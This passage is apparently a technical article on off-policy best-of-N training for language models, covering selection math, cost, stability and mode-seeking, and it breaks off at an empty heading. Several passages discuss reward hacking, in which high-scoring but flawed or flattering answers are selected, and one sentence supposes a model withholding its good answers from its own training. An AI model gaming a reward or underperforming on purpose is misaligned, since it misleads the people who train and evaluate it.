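# Off-policy best-of-N: training a language model on the best answers of another model or an earlier copy

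## Best-of-N training and where its candidates come from

Best-of-N training is a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Engineers take a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, generate N candidate answers, score them, and train a model to produce the highest-scoring one. The model that generates the candidates is the sampler, and the model being trained is the learner. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is a language model choosing words. Candidates are on-policy if the sampler is the learner with its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Candidates from any other source, such as an earlier copy of the learner or another company's model, are off-policy.

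Off-policy candidates are practical because a team can generate them once and reuse them, or take them from a stronger model. It is less clear whether a model learns as much from them as from its own candidates. That depends first on how selecting the best candidate changes the probabilities of different answers.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Any particular long answer is unlikely, even when each token is nearly certain. An answer of 500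 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.007.

The model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, so running it again on the same prompt usually gives a different answer, which is why drawing N candidates is useful. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and higher values bring them closer together. Touvron and colleagues, in *Llama 2* (2023), found that 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for drawing between 10 and 100 outputs from one of their chat models.

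Supervised fine-tuning on an answer changes the weights so that each token of that answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Training minimises −log q(y), where q(y) is the learner's probability of answer y. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to one, other answers lose a little probability, but training does not mark any particular answer as bad. The procedure is the same whoever wrote the answer, so a learner can train on another model's best answers with no change to the code.

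The score can come from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks the answer. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), it returns 1 if the integer at the end of the model's answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier usually runs unit tests. Such a check can still pass a correct number reached by bad reasoning. A reward model is a second network, trained on examples of people preferring one answer to another, that gives any new answer a number. It can grade a summary or a piece of advice, which no simple program can, but it makes mistakes. The reward model trained for chat answers in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) agreed with the human label on about 75% of held-out pairs. Picking the top score out of many candidates tends to select such mistakes, because an answer that the reward model overrates is likely to win. *BOND* (Sessa,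 Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) therefore warns against making N too large.

### One round of training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a round as choosing the prompts, generating N completions for each, scoring them all, and fine-tuning on the top ones. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four candidates each. The first prompt's candidates get rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so only the first is kept. Repeating this for every prompt gives five training examples. The alternative is to take the five highest scores in the whole table, which in Lambert's example selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best candidate scores only 0.6. Best-of-N training in the strict sense uses the per-prompt rule. Lambert also proposes training a second copy on randomly chosen candidates as a control. If the model trained on the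 winners does no better than this copy, the scores carried no useful signal.

The literature often calls this procedure "rejection sampling", a name also used for some closely related methods. The most similar one uses best-of-N only when answering. The system generates N candidates for a user's question and returns the best one, without changing the model's weights. This requires N generations for every question. Training on the best answers is an attempt to do the extra generation once, so that the model can afterwards produce a similar answer in a single generation.

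Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps every candidate that the verifier accepts. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions to each school-level word problem, threw out those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about five distinct ones.

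Keeping every success has a side effect that single-winner training avoids: easy prompts take over the training set. One of Chaudhry's sets had 100 prompts, 34 of them hard for the starting model, with 192 candidates for each. Of the 7,961 correct answers that went into training, only 595, or 7%, came from hard prompts. One winner per prompt would have given the hard prompts about 30% of the examples. (Five prompts had no correct candidate at all, and neither method can do anything with those.)

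Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also trains on the wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the method. It takes a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a weight for each answer. Training then raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its weight. If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. RFT and best-of-N training have no negative weights, so a comparison between on-policy GRPO and off-policy RFT changes both the source of the answers and whether training uses the wrong ones.

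### The distribution of the winner

Suppose the sampler gives answer y probability m(y), and r(y) is its reward. Write F(y) for the chance that a single draw from the sampler scores at most r(y), and G(y) for the chance that it scores strictly below r(y). Assume for now that no two answers have the same score, so that F(y) − G(y) = m(y). The winner scores at most r(y) exactly when all N candidates do, which has probability F(y)^N. It scores below r(y) with probability G(y)^N. The difference is the chance that y itself wins:

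P(y wins) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward, or squaring them all if they are positive, would leave the winner's distribution unchanged.

Suppose a sampler has three possible answers: a wrong one with probability 0.6, a correct but clumsy one with probability 0.3, and a clean one with probability 0.1, with reward increasing in that order. With N = 8, best-of-N selects the wrong answer only if all eight draws produce it, which happens 1.7% of the time. It selects the clumsy answer 41% of the time and the clean one 57%.

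The clean answer has become 5.7 times as probable, and no answer can gain by more than a factor of N. To see this, factorise the formula, writing F and G for F(y) and G(y):

F^N − G^N = (F − G) × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2) G + … + G^(N−1))

The first bracket is m(y). The second has N terms, none larger than 1, so P(y wins) is at most N × m(y). This also makes sense intuitively, because an answer can win only if it is among the candidates, and N draws make that at most N times as likely as one draw. Best-of-N raises an answer's probability by a factor close to N only if the answer is both rare and near the top of the ranking. An answer that the sampler never produces has no chance of winning, whatever its reward.

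The assumption about ties fails with a verifier, because every correct answer scores 1. If the sampler is correct with probability p and ties are broken at random, the winner is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Selection multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is again at most N. The relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change, so correct winners keep the sampler's habits of style and method.

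A second limit concerns the distribution as a whole. The KL divergence from the sampler to the winner's distribution is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of how many times more probable winning made them. It is zero when selection changes nothing. The N-times limit immediately caps it at log N, and Beirami and colleagues prove something tighter:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the expression is about 1.20 at N = 8 and 3.17 at N = 64, so the distribution moves away from the sampler slowly as N grows. Earlier papers had treated the expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove this using a model with two equally likely answers, for which the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit. The three-answer example above comes to 1.06. For long answers, which the sampler rarely repeats, the expression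 is close to exact.

These limits are relative to the sampler, so they ensure that best-of-N is a gentle update only when the candidates are on-policy. With off-policy candidates, an answer can be up to N × m(y)/q(y) times as probable among the winners as under the learner. If the sampler gives some answer 1% of the time and the learner gives it once in a million, then at N = 8 that answer can be 80,000 times as common among the winners as in the learner's own output.

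### Kinds of off-policy source

In the mildest off-policy case, the sampler is a copy of the learner from a few updates earlier. Reinforcement learning systems often draw a batch of answers and make several updates on it, so every update after the first uses answers from slightly outdated weights. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes GRPO this way, with importance weights (the learner's probability of a sample divided by the sampler's) to correct for the mismatch.

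Candidates from the frozen starting model are further off-policy. Chaudhry drew all the RFT candidates once, from the untrained base model, and used them throughout training. Many pipelines fall between these two cases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers drew 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint (saved copy) of the previous training round, and used a reward model to select the best one.

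A larger or smaller relative is a different model from the same family, with similar training data but different abilities. For *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues drew candidates only from the largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its best answers. Yuan and colleagues pooled correct solutions from several LLaMA models of up to 33 billion parameters and trained models of various sizes on the pool, so some models were trained on solutions from smaller ones.

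Candidates from an unrelated model are the furthest off-policy. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a DeepSeek coding model trained on programs written by a smaller Qwen model. Using an outside sampler is common enough that *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines RFT with a separate teacher, such as GPT-4, generating the answers.

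This ordering is only a rough guide, because what matters is the ratio m(y)/q(y) on the winning answers. A heavily trained learner can be further from its starting model than from a close relative. "Off-policy" also differs from "offline", though papers often use the words loosely. Zhao and colleagues use "offline" for training on a fixed dataset and "off-policy" for training on answers that did not come from the current learner. A team that collects new answers from an outside teacher every hour is therefore training online and off-policy.

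### Two targets

Much of the disagreement about off-policy candidates comes from running together two different aims.

One aim is to imitate the best-of-N answers of a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the learner's starting point. Sessa and colleagues state this aim explicitly, as do Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. The target is the distribution of winners when the reference model is the sampler. It does not depend on the learner's current weights, so reference samples are the right training data. Sessa and colleagues show that fine-tuning on the reference model's winners is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the learner to the target distribution, so with enough winners and a flexible enough learner the fit is perfect. The fit may be worse in practice. Amini and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on winners gave a poor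 trade-off between reward and drift when they steered a small model towards positive film reviews. Their own method samples from the learner but still ranks each answer against draws from the reference model.

The other aim is to improve on the learner's current behavior. To do this, Dong and colleagues draw candidates from the current model, fine-tune it on the winners, and draw again from the result. For this aim, reference samples are a substitute for samples from the current learner. They are a perfect substitute at the first update, when the learner and reference are the same model, but become a worse one as the two diverge.

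The three-answer example shows how far the aims of imitation and improvement can diverge. Suppose the learner already matches the reference model's best-of-8 and gives the clean answer 57% of the time. Training on more of the reference model's winners would not improve it, because they also contain the clean answer 57% of the time. The best of eight fresh candidates from the learner, however, would be the clean answer 99.9% of the time. If the learner had reached 90%, continued training on the reference model's winners would pull it back towards 57%, as imitation requires, even though that makes the learner worse.

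Some researchers think candidates from the reference model are enough, and this view has support in cases where the best answers are already fairly common in that model's output. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, accept that offline supervised methods can work well in those cases. When the best answers are rare under the reference model, however, they argue that fresh candidates are necessary and that the sampler has to be updated along with the learner to keep finding better ones. A third view is that even another model's candidates work if someone selects or rewrites them to suit the learner.

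## The case for candidates from a reference or earlier model

With a separate sampler, a team can finish generating answers before it starts training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, argue that methods that learn from a fixed dataset are "more computationally efficient and less prone to reward hacking" than methods that keep sampling from the current model. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring rather than answering well. Recent advocates include Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, who train on a fixed set of answers, and Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, who let the sampler fall more than 400 updates behind the learner.

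### Cost

Generating an answer is slow because the model writes its tokens one at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation takes roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each reinforcement learning step. Its own measurements are 49% for fairly short answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms.

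Generation should take an even larger share of the time in best-of-N training, which generates N answers and trains on only one. Suppose a method that trains on all eight of its answers spends 70% of its time generating and 30% training. If training time is proportional to the number of answers, keeping only the best one cuts training from 30% to about 4% of the original time, and generation becomes roughly 95% of the new total. Generating a pool of answers once and using it for five training runs would then take about 1.2 times as long as generating it for a single run. Lu and colleagues call this approach "infer once, train many". It is useful because teams rarely train only once, since they want to try different learning rates, filters and data mixtures.

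A frozen sampler also makes generation easier to spread over many machines. In synchronous reinforcement learning, every machine waits for the longest answer in the batch before the update can begin, and then has to load the new weights. A machine filling a stored pool can go straight on to the next prompt. Much of the text regenerated during training is also redundant. *SRT* found that a model's answers to the same question are often very similar from one pass through the training set to the next.

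Gulcehre and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed ReST around this saving and tested it on machine translation. In the "Grow" step, the current model translates each source sentence many times and a reward model scores the results. In the "Improve" step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. The team then raises the threshold and trains again on the smaller, better set that remains. The learner changes with each Improve step while the candidates stay the same, so the later steps are off-policy. After several of them, the improved model generates a new pool. (ReST keeps every translation above the threshold, so it is closer to RFT than to strict best-of-N.)

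On a German-to-English dataset, the starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on the whole unfiltered pool raised this to 71.9, and four Improve steps on the same pool raised it to 77.8. A second pool, with three more Improve steps, added another 5.3 points to reach 83.1, but doubled the number of samples from 16 million to 32 million. Filtering and reusing the first pool therefore achieved about half of the total gain. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) later applied a simplified version of the loop to mathematics and code.

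Reusing answers can also save time within an otherwise on-policy method. *REVO* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. Making ten updates on each batch of student answers, instead of one, cut generation from about 70% of the time per step to 32%. A student that reused batches over 50 rounds of generation also did better than one that used each batch once over 200 rounds.

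Preparing candidates in advance does not always save time, however. In *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026), another model wrote two of the six answers per prompt before training began. The learner was a diffusion language model, which can fill in many tokens at once. Total time, including preparation, fell on an arithmetic game and a set of mathematics problems but rose on Sudoku, where the external answers needed two stages of rewriting. The efficiency argument also assumes that a stored candidate improves the learner about as much as a fresh one. If it takes ten stored candidates to replace one fresh one, most of the saving disappears.

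### Stability

Training on a fixed pool is ordinary supervised learning. Two runs with different learning rates train on the same winners, so a difference in their results is easy to interpret. In on-policy training, a small difference in an early update changes the next candidates, which change the next update, so the two runs soon have different training data. A bad update can also make the following candidates worse. Lu and colleagues argue that fixed data removes these feedback loops.

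Differences between software can also cause instability. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and Gholipour and colleagues note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights. This discrepancy affects every update that uses importance weights. Plain fine-tuning on winning answers avoids the problem because it doesn't need the sampler's probabilities, only those that the training software computes for the learner.

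A fixed pool also lets engineers read the winning answers before training. Gulcehre and colleagues list this among the advantages of ReST, since someone may notice that high-scoring answers share an odd feature while those answers are still easy to remove.

Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests that older candidates can also preserve skills that the newest model is losing. The company trained five successive versions of its chat model, V1 to V5. Up to V3, each version learned only from the best answers of the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but according to *Llama 2*, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. For later versions, Meta also trained on the top-scoring answers from all earlier versions.

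*Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but it gives no figures, and the finding about rhymes came from reading outputs rather than from a benchmark. Plausibly, a skill fades if the latest sampler rarely shows it, because few winners then contain it and the next version has less to learn from. The new pool still included answers from the most recent model, so the result is evidence for keeping old candidates alongside new ones, but little evidence about using old candidates alone.

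### A better or cheaper sampler

A better model than the learner is often available for generating answers. Suppose the learner solves a certain problem 1% of the time and another model solves it 20% of the time. The chance that eight candidates include a correct one is 7.7% for the learner and 83% for the other model. The learner would have to generate about 178 candidates to match that. A weaker sampler can also be worth using if it needs so little compute that the team can generate many more candidates.

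The best-known example of a stronger sampler is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek built its first major reasoning model. The company trained a copy of its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone. This copy, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics test, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

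For the main model, the engineers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and another model had made more readable, and then applied reinforcement learning. They drew several answers to each reasoning prompt from the resulting checkpoint and kept the correct ones, except those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 examples, and they added about 200,000 more on subjects such as writing and factual questions.

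The engineers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 800,000 examples for two to three passes, instead of continuing to train the checkpoint that had generated most of them. A final stage of reinforcement learning turned the result into R1. The sampler was therefore a more capable model that had been trained from the learner. Since the engineers kept every correct answer that passed the filters, the method was RFT on off-policy candidates.

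Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. The same examples were then used to train six smaller models, the kind of reuse expected to save compute. However, the 5,000 hours do not include the reinforcement learning that made the sampler good. In this case, on-policy and off-policy training complemented each other, since on-policy training found the better answers and off-policy training passed them on with little extra compute.

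*MintAct* (2026) uses the same division of labor for a model that operates phones, computers and websites and works with visual tools. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of four domains. The specialists attempted tasks in their own domains, and another model judged whether they had succeeded. The developers then trained a single general model on about 90,000 successful attempts, and it improved in all four domains. The general model could not have produced equivalent candidates itself, at least at first, because it had not yet learned what the specialists had.

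A separate sampler also works without the learner's cooperation. A model that generates its own training candidates could withhold its good answers, which would leave nothing worth selecting.

### Limited exploitation of a flawed score

Although best-of-N tends to select a reward model's mistakes, a frozen sampler limits how common a rare mistake can become. Suppose the reward model wrongly ranks one answer above all others, and the reference model writes that answer once in a million attempts. By the N-times limit, which Sessa and colleagues also derive, it can be the best of 64 candidates at most 64 times in a million.

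Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-N is more robust than standard reinforcement learning partly because it uses only the ranking of the candidates.

Repeated on-policy rounds weaken the limit. If the learner reproduces the best-of-64 distribution perfectly and then supplies the next 64 candidates, the new winners follow the original model's best-of-4,096 distribution. Sessa and colleagues give the general rule that M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round with N^M candidates. The one-in-a-million answer would win 0.41% of the time after two rounds, 23% after three, and almost always after four.

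A frozen sampler holds back rare good answers exactly as much as rare bad ones, including an excellent answer that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the rare answers that the reward model ranks highest are mostly mistakes, but not if a reliable verifier scores the answers.

The argument also assumes that the flaw is rare. Almost every long answer is individually improbable, so the flaw's rarity depends on the total probability of all the answers that share it. If 5% of the reference model's answers contain some kind of padding that the reward model scores above everything else, the best of 64 will contain it 96% of the time, even if the candidates are never refreshed.

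Experiments with fixed samplers confirm that this kind of hacking happens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used 12,600 stored answers per prompt from one small model and a second reward model in place of human judgment. As the number of candidates grew, the selection score could keep rising while the second model's score fell. The effect was stronger when the first reward model had less training data or noisier labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise found the worst hacking at N = 512. Neither paper trained a model on the winning answers, but a model that learned to imitate those answers would also learn their faults.

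The argument also assumes that the learner won't exaggerate flaws in its training examples. The N-times limit applies only to the examples, so a model trained on slightly flattering winners could become more flattering than any of them. The argument further assumes that the sampler rarely makes mistakes that the reward model scores highly. A frozen checkpoint that has already been through reinforcement learning against the same reward model may make them quite often.

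A direct test of the argument would change only whether the candidates come from a frozen or a refreshed sampler, and keep the reward model, the training method and the number of candidates the same. No published experiment seems to do this. Gulcehre and colleagues came closest when they compared ReST with PPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method, on a similar amount of data. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. The researchers interpret the fall as possible reward hacking. But PPO also updates the model differently, and ReST keeps the original human translations in its training data, so the frozen pool may not explain the difference in scores.

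The comparison between one pool and two is more informative, because both versions use ReST. The second pool raised the reward model's scores, but human raters gave higher scores to the version that stopped after one. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model becomes less accurate as the learner moves away from its starting point, and suggest retraining it on new human judgments between rounds.

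Other evidence suggests that refreshed candidates need not lead to hacking. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studied a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Improving the answers between rounds left general benchmark scores largely stable, with no consistent sign of hacking, while keeping the data fixed gave worse results on unfamiliar prompts. For *Llama 2*, Meta refreshed its candidates over several rounds and checked the models against a more general reward model. The paper reports no divergence and suggests that the repeated updates may have helped to prevent it.

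Unlike in ReST, Meta kept collecting human judgments and training better reward models as its chat model changed. The danger may therefore come from refreshing the candidates without updating the reward model. Conservative offline training can also amplify reward hacking once online training begins, according to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026).

### Current pipelines

Off-policy answers are still a common starting point. According to Lambert's textbook, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed the R1 recipe, and many developers fine-tune on heavily filtered outputs from existing models before moving on to reinforcement learning.

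The later stages of training have moved towards using the learner's own answers. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a pipeline in which developers fine-tune a model, train several specialist teachers from it, and combine them by on-policy distillation. In this last step, the learner writes an answer and a teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two specialists this way, after each was briefly fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The older approach is still in use, for example in MintAct, which combines its specialists through stored answers.

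Developers are evidently willing to spend compute on generating fresh answers. According to Lambert, Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks, while its reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated more than 100 million answers.

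## The case for candidates from the model being trained

The argument for fresh candidates is that the learner changes during training while a stored pool stays fixed. Suppose the learner solves a problem 20% of the time. Best-of-8 selection then makes correct answers about four times as common among the winners as in the learner's own output, so training on the winners changes the learner a lot. Once the learner solves the problem 95% of the time, the factor falls to 1.05 and training on fresh winners has little effect. Fresh candidates therefore concentrate training on the learner's current mistakes, whereas training on a stored pool keeps moving the learner towards the reference model's solutions, even on problems the learner already solves reliably.

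Fresh candidates also stay close to what the learner can already produce, because the N-times limit then applies to the learner itself.

Finally, each round of sampling can benefit from the training in earlier rounds. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 similar problems on a single try. With eight candidates per problem, it will find a correct answer to about 77 of them. If training on those answers raises the success rate to 5%, eight new candidates per problem will include correct answers to about 337. Eight more per problem from the frozen starting model would again include correct answers to only about 77.

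### Compounding error

A theoretical version of the argument comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions one step at a time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner trained only on situations the expert gets into. A good driver stays on the road, so recordings of that driver contain no examples of steering back onto it. One mistake can put the learner in an unfamiliar situation, where it is likely to make another. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

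Suppose the learner takes T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and has an error rate of ε per step. If ε is measured in the expert's situations, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and each one can spoil up to T steps. If ε is measured in the situations that the learner's own decisions lead to, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The value of u is small when the expert can recover quickly, but can be as large as T when recovery is impossible.

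With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. The limit of 10 is a worst case, but if the first mistake makes that step and every later one bad, the expected number of bad steps is about 4.9, still far more than 0.1.

To get the better guarantee, Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrections and all the earlier data. The process then repeats.

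On-policy best-of-N has no such expert. It supplies only the learner's best-scoring attempts, so the second guarantee does not apply. Suppose the learner makes an early slip in 40% of its attempts, recovers from a tenth of those slips, and always succeeds when it does not slip. It is correct 64% of the time, and only one in 16 of its correct attempts contains a recovery. DAgger would provide a correction for every slip. The current learner's best answers are still more useful here than answers from a sampler that never slips, which would contain no recoveries.

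The gap between 10 and 0.1 also depends on every step being penalized separately. A verifier gives the whole answer one grade, so an answer can fail only once. In the example, the learner departs from the expert at least once in about 9.5% of its answers. Even if every departure made the answer wrong, the learner's accuracy would fall at most about 9.5 percentage points below the expert's. Long answers remain a concern, because at the same error rate a 5,000-token answer will almost certainly contain a departure. Many departures in language, however, are harmless changes of wording.

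Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the T² argument more directly. They analyse the logarithmic loss, −log q(y), which language models minimise in fine-tuning. If the learner can represent the expert exactly and the total reward has a fixed range, the number of examples it needs need not grow with the length of the task. They also prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this. In their small language-generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut than in their control tasks.

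Their main assumption is more plausible when the sampler is an earlier copy of the learner than when a small model imitates a much larger one. Compounding error is therefore a better argument against candidates from a much stronger model than against those from a recent checkpoint.

### Fresh samples and bad answers

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues tried to separate two things that reinforcement learning does and ordinary fine-tuning on stored answers does not. It trains on samples from the current model, and it lowers the probability of bad answers. They sorted the existing methods accordingly:

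| Methods | Samples from the current model | Pushes down bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| Online best-of-N, online RWR, ReST | Yes | No |
| DPO, IPO | No | Yes |
| Offline best-of-N, offline RWR, Pref-FT | No | No |

REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO. RWR (reward-weighted regression) fine-tunes on sampled answers and gives better ones more weight. DPO and IPO learn from pairs of better and worse answers, while Pref-FT fine-tunes only on the better answer in each pair.

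The researchers first tested online best-of-N on a toy problem, with N = 10 and a tiny model that wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reward favored either tokens that the starting model rarely chose or tokens close to its usual choices. For the same total number of samples, the model learned faster and reached a higher reward when the researchers refreshed the candidates more often. The benefit was much larger when the best tokens were rare.

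They then trained language models to write answers of a certain length. The model generated 64, 128, 192 or 256 answers at a time, and each update used 64 of them. With 64, every update used fresh answers, while with 256, the last of four updates used answers from a model three updates old. When the reward favored very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, PPO learned faster if the model generated new answers more often. When the reward favored the average length in the data, about 203, this hardly mattered. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with RWR or REINFORCE also did better with fresher answers on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions.

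A pool of answers stored before training starts would come to lag the model by far more than three updates, so these refresh tests do not show how much such a pool would hurt performance. In the same tests, reusing each batch for a second pass improved online best-of-N on the short-answer task, but many passes made it worse. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on old answers pulls the learner back towards the model that wrote them.

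The effect of pushing down bad answers was measured by comparing methods that all used stored data. On the toy problem, adding a penalty on the losing candidates made offline best-of-N much better and closed its gap with IPO. DPO beat Pref-FT on the short-answer task and on two sets of general instructions, but the two performed similarly when good answers were already common. On AlpacaFarm, DPO had the side effect of making the preferred answers less probable along with the rejected ones, so the lost probability must have gone to answers outside the data.

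The best results came from combining fresh samples with a penalty for bad answers. On the short-answer task, DPO with fresh samples reduced the average length to 1.0 in 0.4 hours, while offline DPO took 1.3 hours to reach the same length. Online RWR, which like best-of-N has no penalty for bad answers, still had an average length of 65.5 after 15.5 hours, so fresh samples alone were not enough to make a method competitive on this task.

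Later work on mathematics found a smaller role for bad answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with RAFT, the method of Dong and colleagues, using four fresh answers per prompt. RAFT trained only on the correct ones, which makes it RFT here. An improved version, RAFT++, added importance weights and limited their effect on each update. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

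| Model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown came as the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell low. Xiong and colleagues think that wrong answers help mainly by keeping the model exploring. But some wrong answers did harm, since REINFORCE improved substantially when the researchers dropped prompts with only wrong answers, which GRPO ignores automatically. Best-of-N with a verifier can skip those prompts too, so its lack of negative examples may be only a modest handicap in mathematics, at least early in training.

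### Mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues say that fresh samples and negative examples both help because they make training "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one common way of solving a problem. A mode-seeking method concentrates probability on some of the good answers, while a mode-covering method spreads it across all of them.

The difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of winners minimises the forward KL, which averages over the target distribution's answers, while the reverse KL averages over the learner's own answers. Suppose the target uses two correct methods equally often and the learner almost always uses the first. As the learner's probability for the second method approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Now suppose the learner uses both methods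 equally often, but 5% of the time gives a wrong answer that the target never gives. The forward KL is then about 0.05, while the reverse KL is infinite.

Fine-tuning on winners can be of either type, depending on which model generated them. If the learner generates new answers for every update and a verifier accepts the correct ones, the average fine-tuning step moves in the direction that raises the learner's success rate fastest. With stored answers, the same code instead moves the learner towards the sampler's mixture of correct answers.

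Forward and reverse KL also behave differently well before training ends. Tajwar and colleagues show that a reverse-KL step on an answer scales with the probability the learner already assigns to that answer. If the target gives two methods 45% each and the learner currently gives them 20% and 2%, a small forward-KL step narrows the relative gap between them, while a reverse-KL step widens it. Reverse KL therefore makes it easier to learn one good method quickly, but the rarer method can remain rare.

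*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats it as a serious fault that GRPO and similar methods tend to settle on a single solution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows, however, that the reverse KL loses its mode-seeking bias when the target distribution is very flat. This analysis allows for an average increase in entropy, but the paper's language-model experiments did not show one.

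Mode-seeking can also protect older skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks, on mathematics and on safety. For a similar gain on the target task, RFT on the starting model's own correct answers caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model's correct answers produced a larger gain than GRPO on instruction following, but even more forgetting than RFT.

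To see why, Chen and colleagues simulated a model with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Learning the new task with the forward KL took probability away from the old peak, whereas the reverse KL mostly moved the new one. When the model had only one peak, the reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than the forward KL. In most of the language-model experiments, removing GRPO's explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, which supports their view that fresh data, rather than the penalty, protects the older skills.

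Thinking Machines found that training a model on a stored set of its own answers can make it worse. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the same model had generated, without selecting the best, and its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. A possible explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the model's distribution by chance, so the first updates change the model and the remaining answers become off-policy.

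### On-policy distillation

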